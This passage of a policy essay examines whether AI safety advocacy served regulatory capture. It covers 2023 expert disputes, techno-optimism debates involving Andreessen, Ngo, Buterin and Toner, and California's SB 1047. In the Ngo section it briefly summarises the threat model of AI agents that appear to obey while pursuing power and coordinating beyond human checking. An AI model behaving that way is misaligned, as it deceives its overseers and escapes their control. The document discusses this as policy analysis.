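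Hinton also argued against open-sourcing powerful models, writing sarcastically, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer." Restricting such models could be sensible if they do resemble weapons, even if Google profited, but if they don't, Hinton's sincerity wouldn't make the restrictions any less harmful.

LeCun softened his charge around this time. He had boasted that "at least one Big Tech company", meaning Meta, was "not lying about AI existential risk". Then he said that lying was "a big word that I haven't used", and that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried". According to VentureBeat, he thought they exaggerated the danger because a superiority complex made them believe that they could be trusted with AI and the public could not. This is a much weaker accusation than deliberate capture. It may also be more useful, because someone who honestly thinks that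 only his own company is careful enough will ask for the same rules as someone deliberately seeking capture.

Hassabis answered on the same Tuesday, the day before Britain's AI Safety Summit opened, while DeepMind was advising the British government on AI. He told CNBC that the company was not seeking regulatory capture and said, "I pretty much disagree with most of those comments from Yann". According to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*, he listed three kinds of risk: present harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by bad actors, and future systems that people might fail to control. He wanted to discuss regulation early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

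That was a reason to regulate, but it did little to answer LeCun, who had said that the rules would leave AI in a few companies' hands. Hassabis described misuse as a question of "access to these systems", which LeCun feared the rules would restrict. Denying bad motives was also weak evidence of good ones, since an executive with bad motives would have denied them too.

Bengio told Insider on Thursday 2 November that he disagreed with LeCun's suggestion that Altman and others were pushing for regulation to control the industry, according to *Table of Contents* (2023), a blog that reposted the interview. But he mostly argued about the evidence. LeCun had said that AI would not wipe out humanity, and Bengio replied that "he doesn't know — nobody knows". Bengio said LeCun accepted that AI might reach human-level abilities within a few years to a few decades, and that with so much uncertainty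 the stakes were too high to dismiss the danger. In Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023), he also advised governments to listen to independent voices as well as technology companies, and called the concentration of power "the number two problem".

Bengio's reply was better than Hinton's or Hassabis's because it identified the underlying disagreement. Ng thought people predicting a catastrophe should show how it would happen, while Bengio thought people building a powerful technology should have strong evidence that it wouldn't cause one. Who should bear the burden of proof depends on how bad the outcome could be and the drawbacks of precautions, not on anyone's financial interests.

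LeCun had also narrowed the policy dispute on 1 November, writing that regulating products was fine, and necessary for things like driving assistance, but that he opposed regulating research and development, "particularly with arbitrary limits on computation levels". This is a reasonable objection to a compute threshold, regardless of his job at Meta.

Critics who cared more about present-day harms had a different theory of what the companies wanted. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, called the fear of extinction a "quasi-religious ideology" that big companies were using to promote their products and strengthen their position. She and others thought it distracted people from copyright theft and lost jobs. Ng feared that talk of extinction would lead to too much regulation, while Whittaker's side feared too little of the right kind. A company could want both heavy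 rules for its competitors and light rules for its own use of copyrighted work. But the two theories predict different lobbying, and critics who said only that "Big Tech" benefited from the fear did not have to choose between them.

### How much a motive matters

People can be right about something they profit from, so nobody can refute a claim about AI by finding out who paid for it.

Most senators can't check technical claims, though, so they have to decide which witnesses to trust. It helps to ask how much more likely a witness would be to give a warning if the danger were real than if it were not. Suppose a senator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of AI system is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. The figures below are invented.

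- A witness with nothing to gain would warn the senator 80% of the time if the danger were real, and 20% of the time if it were not. The warning is four times likelier if the danger is real, so the odds rise to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.
- A lobbyist would give the warning 90% of the time in either case. The senator learns nothing, and the probability stays at 10%.
- A witness who would lose money by speaking out might do so 40% of the time if the danger were real, and only 4% if it were not. The odds rise to 10 to 9, or about 53%.

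If a lobbyist has an ulterior motive for warning a senator that an AI system is dangerous, the warning is worthless as evidence, but the motive gives the senator no reason to think the system is safe. Andreessen and Ng sometimes wrote as if such motives were a reason to think AI was safe.

Agreement among witnesses is also stronger evidence if they reached their opinions separately. Three disinterested witnesses who did so would multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, and raise the probability to about 88%. If two of them were only repeating the third, the probability would stay at 31%.

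### Professors, shareholders and grantees

A professor who owns no shares in an AI company is the hardest witness to dismiss. Alarm may bring attention and speaking fees, as Ng said, but well-known scepticism may bring them too. Still, while Hinton's experience made him worth hearing on what neural networks might do, it was little help to senators in judging whether a licence would keep startups out of the market.

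The motives of laboratory staff with equity are harder to judge. A company that calls its own product dangerous seems to be speaking against its interests, which would normally make it more believable. Ng later pointed out that the warning can also attract investors, who may reason that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot.

The policies that laboratory staff ask for are a better guide to their sincerity than how worried they sound. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, tweeted in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". This is some evidence of sincerity, since critics expected licences to help his company. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including Amodei and Meta's chief scientist, had asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development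 if that ever became necessary. A slowdown that stopped their own companies could lower the value of their shares, while one that stopped only the companies behind them could raise it, so the request's value as evidence of sincerity depends on the details. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that month that the people lobbying hardest for regulation had "the most to lose from an AI slowdown", and also that critics expected the rules to entrench their companies.

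Levine's denial of "pecuniary interests" is easy to believe of grant-funded researchers, who usually have no shares to protect. But a foundation can distort a debate without bribing anyone. If it funds people who already share its concerns, they can all be sincere and still become far more common in Washington than among experts generally. Their agreement may then look like independent confirmation, even though one foundation chose them all.

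This is the strongest part of Politico's case, and promises about investment profits don't address it. But it doesn't show that the grantees are wrong. The sensible response is to disclose the funding, consult people outside the network, and judge a licensing proposal by its contents.

### The accusers had interests too

Most of the critics were also suspect by the standard they applied to safety researchers. Ng illustrated the harm of AI fears with students who took courses from Kira Learning, a portfolio company of his investment firm, AI Fund. LeCun's employer released open models and stood to lose from limits on them.

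Hinton, LeCun, Ng and Tegmark argued again in late November, joined by Cédric O, a former French minister who had gone to work for Mistral, a French language model company. In *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, Marcus noted that O had arguably reversed his position on regulation. Marcus declared Tegmark the winner on regulation, but thought LeCun argued better than Hinton about whether AI understands anything.

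Investors eventually spent far more openly than Open Philanthropy had. In 2025, Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes politicians who want to regulate AI, according to *A16Z*, a collection of passages from Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave another $50 million. These donations count against the claims that AI companies always want more regulation and that only safety advocates have rich backers.

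Ng came close to giving up the argument from motives. In his second Halloween letter, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch a year after the first, he again listed reasons why people might exaggerate the danger. He added that alarmists who get attention may feel bound to stay consistent with what they have already said, which is true of sceptics too. But he admitted that a particular person's motives are hard to guess, and concluded that "arguments based on substantive issues ultimately carry the most weight". LeCun was still using the argument in May 2026, after founding an AI company himself. Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) reported that he was telling people not to listen to chief executives because of their "vested interest" in the products they sell.

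### What a16z told the House of Lords

On the investors' side, a16z also made a plainly false factual claim in written evidence to a 2023 inquiry into large language models by a committee of Britain's House of Lords. The firm acknowledged that safety advocates often call AI models "black boxes", because nobody can see the logic behind their conclusions. But it said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models.

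Researchers had made some progress in explaining what happens inside models but were far from resolving the problem. The mistaken claim that it had been resolved favoured a16z's position on open models. If anyone could read a model's reasons from its weights, outsiders could check a downloaded model much as programmers check ordinary open-source code, and there would be less need for official testing. Publishing the weights lets more people study a model, but it doesn't show them what the model is aiming at.

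Alexander wrote in February 2024 that no AI researcher would support the claim. He thought a16z either did not understand the basics of a field it was investing in or was committing perjury. The firm had made the same claim in a November 2023 letter to President Biden, which LeCun signed along with Andreessen and the programmer John Carmack. Carmack later said that he hadn't proofread the letter, and both he and Martin Casado of a16z conceded that the claim was false. Carelessness is another possibility, and it explains a signature at least as well as dishonesty does, even that of LeCun, a Turing Award winner who must have known better.

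The rest of Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* was more reasonable. The firm argued that academics could not afford to build such models themselves and needed open ones to take part in research at all. That would be true whatever the firm had invested in.

The committee's report, published in February 2024, warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture and said the British government had focused too much on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The peers thus shared some of a16z's main worries, and one false sentence in the firm's evidence was not a reason to reject them.

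## Replies that accepted the fear of concentrated power, October 2023 to 2025

On 16 October 2023, three days after Politico's article on Open Philanthropy, Andreessen listed the targets of his two charges together. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" gives twelve names for what he considers a sixty-year campaign "against technology and against life". "Existential risk" is first and "trust and safety" eighth, and the list also includes sustainability and risk management. In June he had argued that fear of extinction and the policing of speech were connected, but the manifesto only lists them together. Its language was milder than when he called his opponents paid doomers. He wrote that his enemies were "not bad people" but bad ideas, according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*.

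Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* pointed out that Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, which employs many people in trust and safety. The list also fits Mowshowitz's theory in *The Dial of Progress* that people like him treat any call for caution as a threat to progress in general.

Several of the people who answered him liked technology as much as he did and feared central control nearly as much. That left them with a hard problem. If one careless or malicious group could cause a catastrophe with AI, somebody has to be able to stop that group, and whoever has that much power could also abuse it.

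Marcus, in *Two kinds of Techno-Optimism*, hardly touched the problem of concentrated power. He called himself a techno-optimist, said he had founded two AI companies, and thought optimists should work on the risks instead of treating the people who notice them as enemies. He complained that Andreessen cited 56 allies and nobody who disagreed, and that Andreessen never acknowledged that airworthiness rules keep aeroplanes extremely safe. Aviation is a good example of regulation that works, but it won't reassure anyone who worries about concentration, because Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners.

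### Ngo's techno-humanism

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, accepted far more of the manifesto. In his essay "Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century", he wrote that Andreessen's philosophy had been right for almost all of human history. One of his examples was a malaria vaccine that spent 23 years in clinical trials, six of them because the World Health Organization wanted further precautions after other regulators had approved it. He also wrote that centralised power is "inevitably captured or subverted", which goes further than Yandle, who thought no interest group fully controls its regulators.

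Ngo saw three weaknesses in techno-optimism: technology can make wars bigger, it can make exploitation (above all factory farming) bigger, and it can let a reckless or malicious person do more damage. He thought optimists had partial answers to all three, and that he would still be a techno-optimist if these were the only problems.

AI changed Ngo's mind because the argument for liberty depends on who makes the choices. People who are free to decide for themselves tend to improve the world by their own standards, while AI agents that make a large share of the decisions will improve it by theirs. Ngo thought these agents would most likely be good teachers and advisers, but he also thought they might develop values that conflict with human values, appear to obey, and keep making choices that increase their own power. They would be hard to catch because they could coordinate better than people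 can and do work that nobody can check.

This is a better argument than comparing AI to Chernobyl, because it explains why the excellent record of free markets may be a poor guide to AI: humans made the decisions in all of that record. Andreessen could still answer that AI will never have values of its own. Ngo replied that nobody understands how an AI system's motivations develop, which is a reason for caution but doesn't show that Ngo is right.

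Ngo warned that people had often used calculations about enormous stakes to justify totalitarianism. If humanity might one day fill a galaxy, for example, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction seems to outweigh any number of lives today. He wanted better "steering wheels" and "brakes", by which he meant research into artificial minds, prediction markets, better voting systems and ways to verify the output of AI systems.

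Most of that would take a long time. He asked for much stronger mechanisms to prevent the deployment of the next weapon that could destroy the world, but didn't describe any. One reader asked whether he meant to stop people from building the weapon or only from using it. Preventing construction means watching everyone who could make the weapon, while preventing use might only require watching the few people who have it.

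### Why Buterin feared a single project

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered the manifesto in late November with "My techno-optimism", an essay of about 10,000 words that Fortune (2023) covered that week. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) worked through the essay almost passage by passage in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*. He admired it but found several weaknesses.

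Buterin wrote that the costs of delaying technology by even a decade are "incredibly high". But he considered AI one of the very few inventions that are a new type of mind, and thought it might overtake ours. He asked readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and thought that with enough time to talk, they could probably persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free. He thought people giving orders to a superintelligent machine would be in the child's position. He also expected societies that insisted on human control to lose out to those that didn't. Nielsen replied that being outclassed doesn't always mean losing control, since chess computers have been far better than people for years and show no sign of taking over the world championship.

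Buterin was just as frightened of AI that obeys. Dictators have always needed many people to watch everyone else, and soldiers willing to fight. OpenAI was serving more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and he feared that similar technology would let a 500-person elite, or a five-person board, rule a country. A dictator with a robot army could take offence at something on Twitter in the evening and invade a neighbour before midnight, and solving alignment would only make that army more reliable.

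That is why Buterin distrusted many of the plans for making AI safe. One was MAGIC, a proposed multinational consortium that would build highly capable AI on everyone's behalf. Another was the "pivotal act", in which someone uses a powerful AI system once to rearrange the world so that people stay in charge afterwards. He thought such plans led to "a minimal AI world government", and that people didn't trust anyone enough to run it. In nine Twitter polls, he had asked his followers whether they would prefer one group to have AI to itself for a decade or everyone to wait ten years. The group was different in each poll, and the choices included companies, governments and international bodies. A majority chose the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

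Nielsen objected that Buterin's followers tend to want an alternative to state currencies, so their answers aren't surprising. The question also makes delay look easier than it is, because stopping every laboratory in the world for ten years would take a good deal of central power too.

Buterin didn't think free competition was the answer either. Some opponents of a single project wanted many companies to build AI systems so that none could dominate, which was much like Andreessen's plan in June. Buterin had found it difficult to keep several rival groups going within Ethereum, and he knew that many ordinary markets turn into monopolies. If AI systems can improve themselves, the best one may pull ahead very quickly, and no human institution would be strong enough to restore the balance. Nielsen thought this was probably true. On this view, Andreessen's plan could lead to the concentration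 of power he feared even if it were fully adopted.

### Defence instead of a world government

Buterin called his alternative "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential, the last meaning that people should speed up some technologies more than others. The argument goes like this:

1. Some technologies make it easier to attack people, and others make it easier to protect them.
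2. When attacking is easy, people need a strong protector, and the protector can oppress them.
3. When defending is easy, small groups can look after themselves, as the Swiss have done behind their mountains.
4. Developers should therefore put more of their effort into defensive technology, especially the kind that works without a central authority.

Better air filters in schools would slow the spread of an engineered virus as well as a natural one. Installing them doesn't require anyone to decide who may study viruses, and it doesn't give anyone power over the people breathing the air. Buterin (2024) presented *The d/acc Vision* at a November 2024 summit on subjects including biological defence, decentralised AI and better ways for the public to work out what is true.

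He had seen decentralised groups deal badly with harm when he advised Gitcoin, which divides money among public projects according to how many people support them. Some of the largest sums went to Twitter influencers whom many people disliked. He suggested letting people pay to reduce a project's share, and "lots of people hated it". He concluded that groups without a leader are fairly good at rewarding what they like but much worse at punishing what they don't, which is one reason even democratic organisations often leave punishment to a board.

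Buterin concluded from this that trying to agree on which offences society should act against could do more harm than tolerating a few "weirdos and jerks". He accepted that some people say disgusting things and that the hurt is real. He therefore shared much of Andreessen's fear of censorship while also believing that AI might kill everyone, a combination that the manifesto's list does not allow for.

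He hoped that people might eventually merge with superintelligent AI through brain-computer interfaces that an open-source movement would develop. Nielsen was more pessimistic. He pointed out that he can in principle change his open-source web browser, but in practice he is stuck with what he gets. Very few people have the skill or time to change such software, so open code leaves most of the control with the people who write it.

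### How far defence can go

Nielsen called the essay "a terrific vision", but he wanted to know who would pay for it. Safety is a public good. People benefit whether or not they pay, so companies supply too little of it. The makers of the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. Buterin hadn't explained how to change the market. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, soon interviewed him about the essay and directed listeners to one small attempt, a programme for founders of defensive companies at Entrepreneur First, which invests in startups. The programme might help a company that can sell its product, but it doesn't solve the problem of how to fund protection that nobody has a reason to buy.

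Nielsen also doubted that anyone could reliably sort technologies into offensive and defensive. Many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. A vaccine saves lives, but a government could kill people by withholding it.

Nielsen's main worry was "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could wreck civilisation and that nobody yet knows how to make, but that would be trivial to make once someone did. Societies usually deal with a dangerous technology by noticing the damage and responding, as they did with the hole in the ozone layer. A LessWrong reader made a similar objection to Buterin, asking what happens if the first version of a problem is already big enough to kill everyone. Nielsen thought the only sensible policy for a recipe for ruin was to avoid discovering it, and d/acc offers no way to do that.

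Simple arithmetic shows where defence helps. If each of n groups has a probability p of attempting something catastrophic in a given year, and defences stop a share s of the attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p(1 − s))^n. The formula assumes the groups act independently. The figures below are invented.

- Ten developers, each with a 0.1% chance and no defences against them, produce a risk of about 1% a year.
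- A thousand such developers produce a risk of about 63%.
- If defences stop 99% of the attempts, the risk from a thousand developers falls back to about 1%.
- If ten million people can each make the attempt, and the chance for each is only one in a million, the same defences leave a risk of nearly 10% a year.

Good defences can therefore achieve the same result as limiting AI to ten developers, without giving those ten power over everyone else. Buterin's plan works best in such cases. It fails when almost anyone can make the attempt, or when no defence works, as with Nielsen's recipes. A single controlling project would reduce the number of groups to one, but if that project went wrong, nobody outside it would be strong enough to intervene. The formula doesn't count the tyranny that Buterin feared, which could happen without such a catastrophe.

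### Ngo's warning to his own side

Ngo returned to the subject in a talk to effective altruists in Boston, shortly before the American election of November 2024. He thought AI safety was entering a third wave. The first had produced the ideas and the second the organisations, and now the movement was large enough to change the world by accident. He argued that a startup that makes a mistake usually just goes out of business, but people who get AI regulation wrong can do enormous harm.

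Ngo argued that well-meaning environmentalists had made climate change much worse by blocking nuclear power, and he could imagine AI safety doing something similar. A ban on open models might hold back interpretability research. Rules might stop companies from using safety techniques. Central control of AI might even make it easier for an AI system to take over, since there would be only one thing to seize. He also mentioned "making AI really annoying", which Christiano had worried about two years earlier.

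Ngo divided people worried about AI into two camps. One wants central control because it fears anarchy, in which any small group can make a bioweapon. The other wants to spread power out because it fears concentrated power, with a few officials, companies or AI systems running everything. He thought both camps had valid concerns and that American politics was polarizing them, with Democrats leaning towards the first and Republicans towards the second. He expected most of his audience to be in the first camp and put himself closer to the second.

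The talk also granted much of Andreessen's censorship charge. Ngo, an alignment researcher, said that someone who controls a social media algorithm can only nudge people in fairly obvious ways, while someone who controls AI could very flexibly shape how everyone in a country interacts with it. Andreessen had expressed the same fear in June.

Some of Ngo's evidence was shaky. He said that the American economy had grown much faster than Europe's since 2000, and he attributed the difference mainly to regulation. A commenter replied that population growth explained nearly all of it. America's economy had grown by about 55% and its population by 20%, while Europe's had grown by 35% and 5%, so output per person had risen by about 29% in both places. Others then cited studies that did find a widening gap in productivity.

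Other commenters disputed Ngo's account of where political groups stand. They wrote that people on the left are deeply suspicious of AI companies' power and that many want to break up large firms. Ngo agreed about corporate power but thought that people close to government found it hard to oppose the growth of the state.

He wanted something like the American constitution, which tries to prevent both anarchy and tyranny by making each part of government check the others. He said an agency that could veto AI products would not be enough, because both camps would have to trust the system. He also hoped that governments could use AI themselves, for example to get a neutral opinion on a political dispute. He admitted that he didn't know what any of this would look like. The constitution is a useful comparison only up to a point, because its checks work slowly. People can usually repeal a bad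 law, but they may have no chance to correct a single catastrophic AI release.

### Landau-Taylor's critique of the movement

Ben Landau-Taylor, an analyst who had been active on LessWrong from 2012 to about 2016, thought the movement's whole political strategy was a mistake. But *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) briefly rejected Andreessen's charge of censorship against it. Landau-Taylor wrote that other groups, worried about misinformation and algorithmic bias, wanted to censor chatbots and had borrowed the authority of people who feared extinction. Some of the people who feared extinction allied with those groups, and others denounced them.

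He was much harsher on the question of concentrated power. He believed that if campaigners convinced the American government that AI was too important and too dangerous for private companies, the government would develop it for the military rather than regulate it to a halt. It had done this with other powerful technologies for a century, and it would probably employ the same researchers. A campaign to restrain a few companies would then have given the technology to the most powerful state in the world.

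He argued that the movement had already made this mistake once. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Yudkowsky's arguments about the power of AI also inspired the team that founded OpenAI. In 2013, Landau-Taylor had asked two leading figures whether warning people about AI might encourage them to build it. Both thought that was entirely plausible, and neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk. This is fairly damning, though it doesn't show that without the movement nobody would have built the same systems a few years later.

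He also argued against delaying AI to gain time. A delay would help only if society became better at handling AI, he argued, and he thought American institutions were getting worse. The plan made sense to him only if the movement expected to take power itself, and he saw nothing in its record to suggest that it would use power well. He therefore aimed the capture charge at a political movement, and saw the AI companies as opportunists that had taken its money and researchers.

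Many of the replies came from LessWrong, where a post under the same title, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, drew a long discussion. The best reply was that he had misunderstood the purpose of a delay. Most people who want one hope to use it for technical research on alignment, which tends to build up from year to year, unlike the quality of a government. That answers his argument if the research is going well, but the commenters disagreed about whether it was. One guessed that it had a 25% chance of success even with a hundred years to work on it.

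Another commenter thought he had exaggerated how many policy groups wanted a pause. Most, the commenter said, were asking for transparency, more safety research and the groundwork for international agreements, all of which could be useful without slowing anything down. Someone from PauseAI, which does want a pause, answered that a treaty would first require a public that understands AI and governments that listen to that public, and that achieving both would leave the world better prepared even without a treaty.

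Buterin's warning about the military got weaker answers. One commenter thought soldiers would be more careful than technology founders because they are used to thinking about adversaries. Another pointed out that around $0.1 billion was being spent on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable, so a government that cared about both could multiply safety spending far more easily. Both may be right, but a careful military project would still be a single project backed by an army, which is what he feared.

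On the EA Forum's page for *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a commenter conceded that the safety movement had achieved "the exact opposite" of its goals by setting off an arms race. The commenter still wanted to slow down, because dangerous AI would probably cause some smaller disasters first, and a slower pace would leave more time to learn from them. This is a good reason for delay if smaller disasters do come first, but it doesn't help if the first disaster is ruinous.

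Landau-Taylor himself advised improving institutions in general, so that governments, universities and companies would be competent whenever the moment came. He could be patient because he saw no good reason to think that superintelligence was near. He didn't say what a competent government should do about AI, which someone who does think superintelligence is near would need to know.

### Toner on dynamism and stasis

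The fullest concession came from Helen Toner, who was much closer to the centre of the field and had been on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023. Adam Thierer, the free-market analyst who had opposed licensing in 2023, recommended Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998) to her. Postrel contrasts "dynamism", a world of constant experiment and competition, with "stasis", a world kept stable by planning and control.

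Toner (2025), in *We’re Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, applied the second label to several of the field's favourite ideas:

- **Fewer projects.** Many people assumed, for a long time without question, that it would be safer to have only a few leading AI projects, or just one. A few could coordinate more easily if they got close to dangerous AI, and governments could watch them more easily.
- **Non-proliferation.** Some wanted to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous technology in as few hands as possible.
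- **Licensing.** Toner wrote that people working on existential risk had treated licences as a "go-to policy recommendation for months" in 2023. She helped to run two workshops that August on how licensing might work, and they concluded that it wasn't feasible, at least then.

Toner's account of licensing agrees with what prominent researchers proposed that year. The first item may be the more important admission, because companies that lead the market benefit greatly when a field of experts thinks they should have fewer competitors. Toner didn't accuse anyone of wanting to help those companies, and the experts' reasons were about safety.

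The idea that AI could keep a dictatorship in power permanently was not new, but in her experience people had only begun to treat it as a reason to distrust central control in the previous year or two. Quintin Pope had made that argument in September 2023 and Buterin two months later, well before it became popular.

Toner rejected the claim that safety advocates dislike technology or want to remove every risk. The ones she knew were early adopters who admired the industrial revolution and liked to bet on unlikely but large successes. She also argued that a bad solution doesn't make the problem go away. A world in which AI has killed or sidelined everyone isn't dynamic, even if its machines are busy, and neither is one in which a few people have used AI to take power and keep it. If the field prevented the first outcome by causing the second, she wrote, "we haven't succeeded".

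She said she had no real solutions, but she listed some policies that suit Postrel's ideas. Transparency lets people act on what they know and criticise what they see. Independent auditors can help developers make credible promises. Open models let more people experiment, and defensive technology of the kind Buterin advocates may reduce the danger. None of these requires a central controller, and a small company could manage most of them.

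Whether they are enough depends on how bad the technology is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys any civilisation that discovers it. He suggested that only constant worldwide surveillance could give general protection against such technologies. When people ask Toner what she would do instead, she gives three answers. First, if black balls exist, humanity is probably doomed. Second, safety researchers have concentrated too much on black balls, without considering the harm their remedies would do if none exist. Third, many dangerous technologies are probably only grey, so the risk depends on how a society is organised.

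The last answer is the useful one, because better defences and more warning can greatly reduce the risk from a grey ball, as in the case of the thousand developers. In the first answer, Toner concedes that she has no remedy for a technology that would be catastrophic in any single group's hands. Surveillance might work, but she would count a world under that much control as a failure too.

She supported open models, except that she wanted "some precautionary friction" before anyone released a frontier model openly. She didn't say who would impose it or how long it would last. A few weeks of testing by the developer would hardly concentrate power, but a government veto over each release would closely resemble the licensing that her workshops had found unworkable.

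## The capture charge tested against real bills, 2024 to 2026

Toner's workshops abandoned licensing in August 2023, and most American safety bills over the next three years did not include it. Those bills test the capture charge better than the 2023 hearings did, because anyone can read a bill's thresholds and exemptions, and companies have to decide whether to spend money fighting it.

If Andreessen was right that safety rules build a cartel, at least some incumbents should have backed the bills, and the bills should have burdened small companies most. Incumbents may still want a bill that burdens them, because large companies can gain market share by "raising their rivals' costs", as the R Street Institute describes. For example, a rule that costs a large company $10 million a year should be worth it to the company if the rule keeps out a competitor that would have taken $200 million of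 its sales. So a burden on incumbents doesn't refute the charge, but serious opposition from them is evidence against it, because few companies pay lobbyists to defeat a rule they expect to profit from.

### What SB 1047 required

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill aimed at preventing catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. Safety advocates backed the bill, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its three sponsors, the outside groups that promote a bill in the legislature.

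Both houses passed it in late August. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the developer of a covered model had four main duties:

1. Before training the model, the developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol explaining how it would test for dangers.
2. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. Harm from information that an ordinary person could already find elsewhere didn't count.
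3. From 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor every year and send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance.
4. It had to report safety incidents to the attorney general, and it could not punish employees who reported serious risks.

The bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned (trained further) someone else's covered model took on the bill's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

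The licensing proposals of 2023 had not solved the problem that cheaper computing would bring smaller companies under the rules. SB 1047 addressed this by exempting any training run that cost less than $100 million, even if it used 10^26 operations. State officials could have changed the number of operations from 2027, but only the legislature could have lowered the dollar figure. However, the exemption would also have covered dangerous models that were cheap to train.

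The bill also provided for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, partly to give startups and university researchers access to computing power, though only if the legislature later funded it. It would be odd for a company that wanted regulation to limit competition to ask the state to provide computing power to its competitors.

### How the legislature weakened it

The June draft had been much closer to a licence. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from an auditor before releasing a covered model, and a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have decided which auditors could issue one. The Division could also have charged developers fees. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection insisted in *SB 1047* (2024) that the bill created no "state-sponsored licensing regime", but requiring a certificate from a state-approved auditor before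 release is very similar to requiring a licence.

Other parts of the June draft would have suited incumbents less well. They required developers that sold access to covered models to publish uniform prices, and barred them from using anticompetitive terms.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) attacked the bill in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. The firm wrote that many AI startups, including several it had invested in, had raised well over $100 million to train models. It argued that developers would have to describe their models' risks under penalty of perjury, and that startups would need expensive outside counsel, while large companies had "armies of lawyers". It predicted that this would result in "handicapping entrepreneurs and open source projects to the benefit of big tech".

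Some of the firm's objections were fair. Legal costs do weigh more on a company that has just managed its first $100 million training run than on Google. The draft also set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so falling prices would gradually have brought smaller companies under the bill. But raising $100 million is different from spending it on one training run, and the firm was wrong to claim that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The duties fell on developers, and the draft counted a company as a developer only if it trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with an enormous amount of computation.

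The letter's opening pages describe "open pushback and widespread concerns from nearly every major developer and investor" in AI, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill would benefit big tech.

Later that month, the legislature dropped the Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury. It added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. Audits became annual checks, and developers did not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The final bill required "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, instead of the June draft's "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. These changes met several of a16z's objections, but the firm still opposed the bill.

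### Who wanted it

When the bill passed the Assembly, Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, the startup incubator Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on it. CalMatters (2024) also listed Google and Meta among the opponents. According to ThePrint, Meta had told Wiener that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August that it supported the bill's focus on safety but that only the federal government should regulate frontier models, because weapons of mass destruction are a matter of national security. It warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He had a point, since the letter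 objects almost entirely to California being the regulator.

In July, Anthropic had offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. On the day OpenAI wrote its letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and what the company had asked for. It said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. The Frontier Model Division had been one of its main complaints, because it thought a government body could not yet write good detailed rules for such a young field. It still worried that the attorney general could go to court before any harm had occurred.

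Anthropic used its influence to make the bill less burdensome, which is the opposite of what Andreessen's theory predicts. A company trying to keep startups out would have wanted the bill to keep the certificate and the fees.

The other well-known supporter in the industry was Elon Musk, who had founded xAI the year before. So the frontier companies most favourable to the bill were two of the youngest, and the older ones opposed it, which would be unusual for a barrier to entry. Even if Anthropic and xAI wanted to keep out companies newer than themselves, OpenAI and Google were better established and should have been at least as keen to do so.

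Some of the academics who had favoured licences in 2023 later accepted much weaker rules. In August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They defended it partly on the grounds that it created no licensing regime, didn't require developers to get an agency's permission to train or release a model, and left companies to assess their own risks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, told readers that the bill hardly affected them unless they spent $100 million training a model, spent $10 million fine-tuning one, or rented out a very large computer cluster. He thought it was the best light-touch bill anyone was going to get.

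### What the opposition proves

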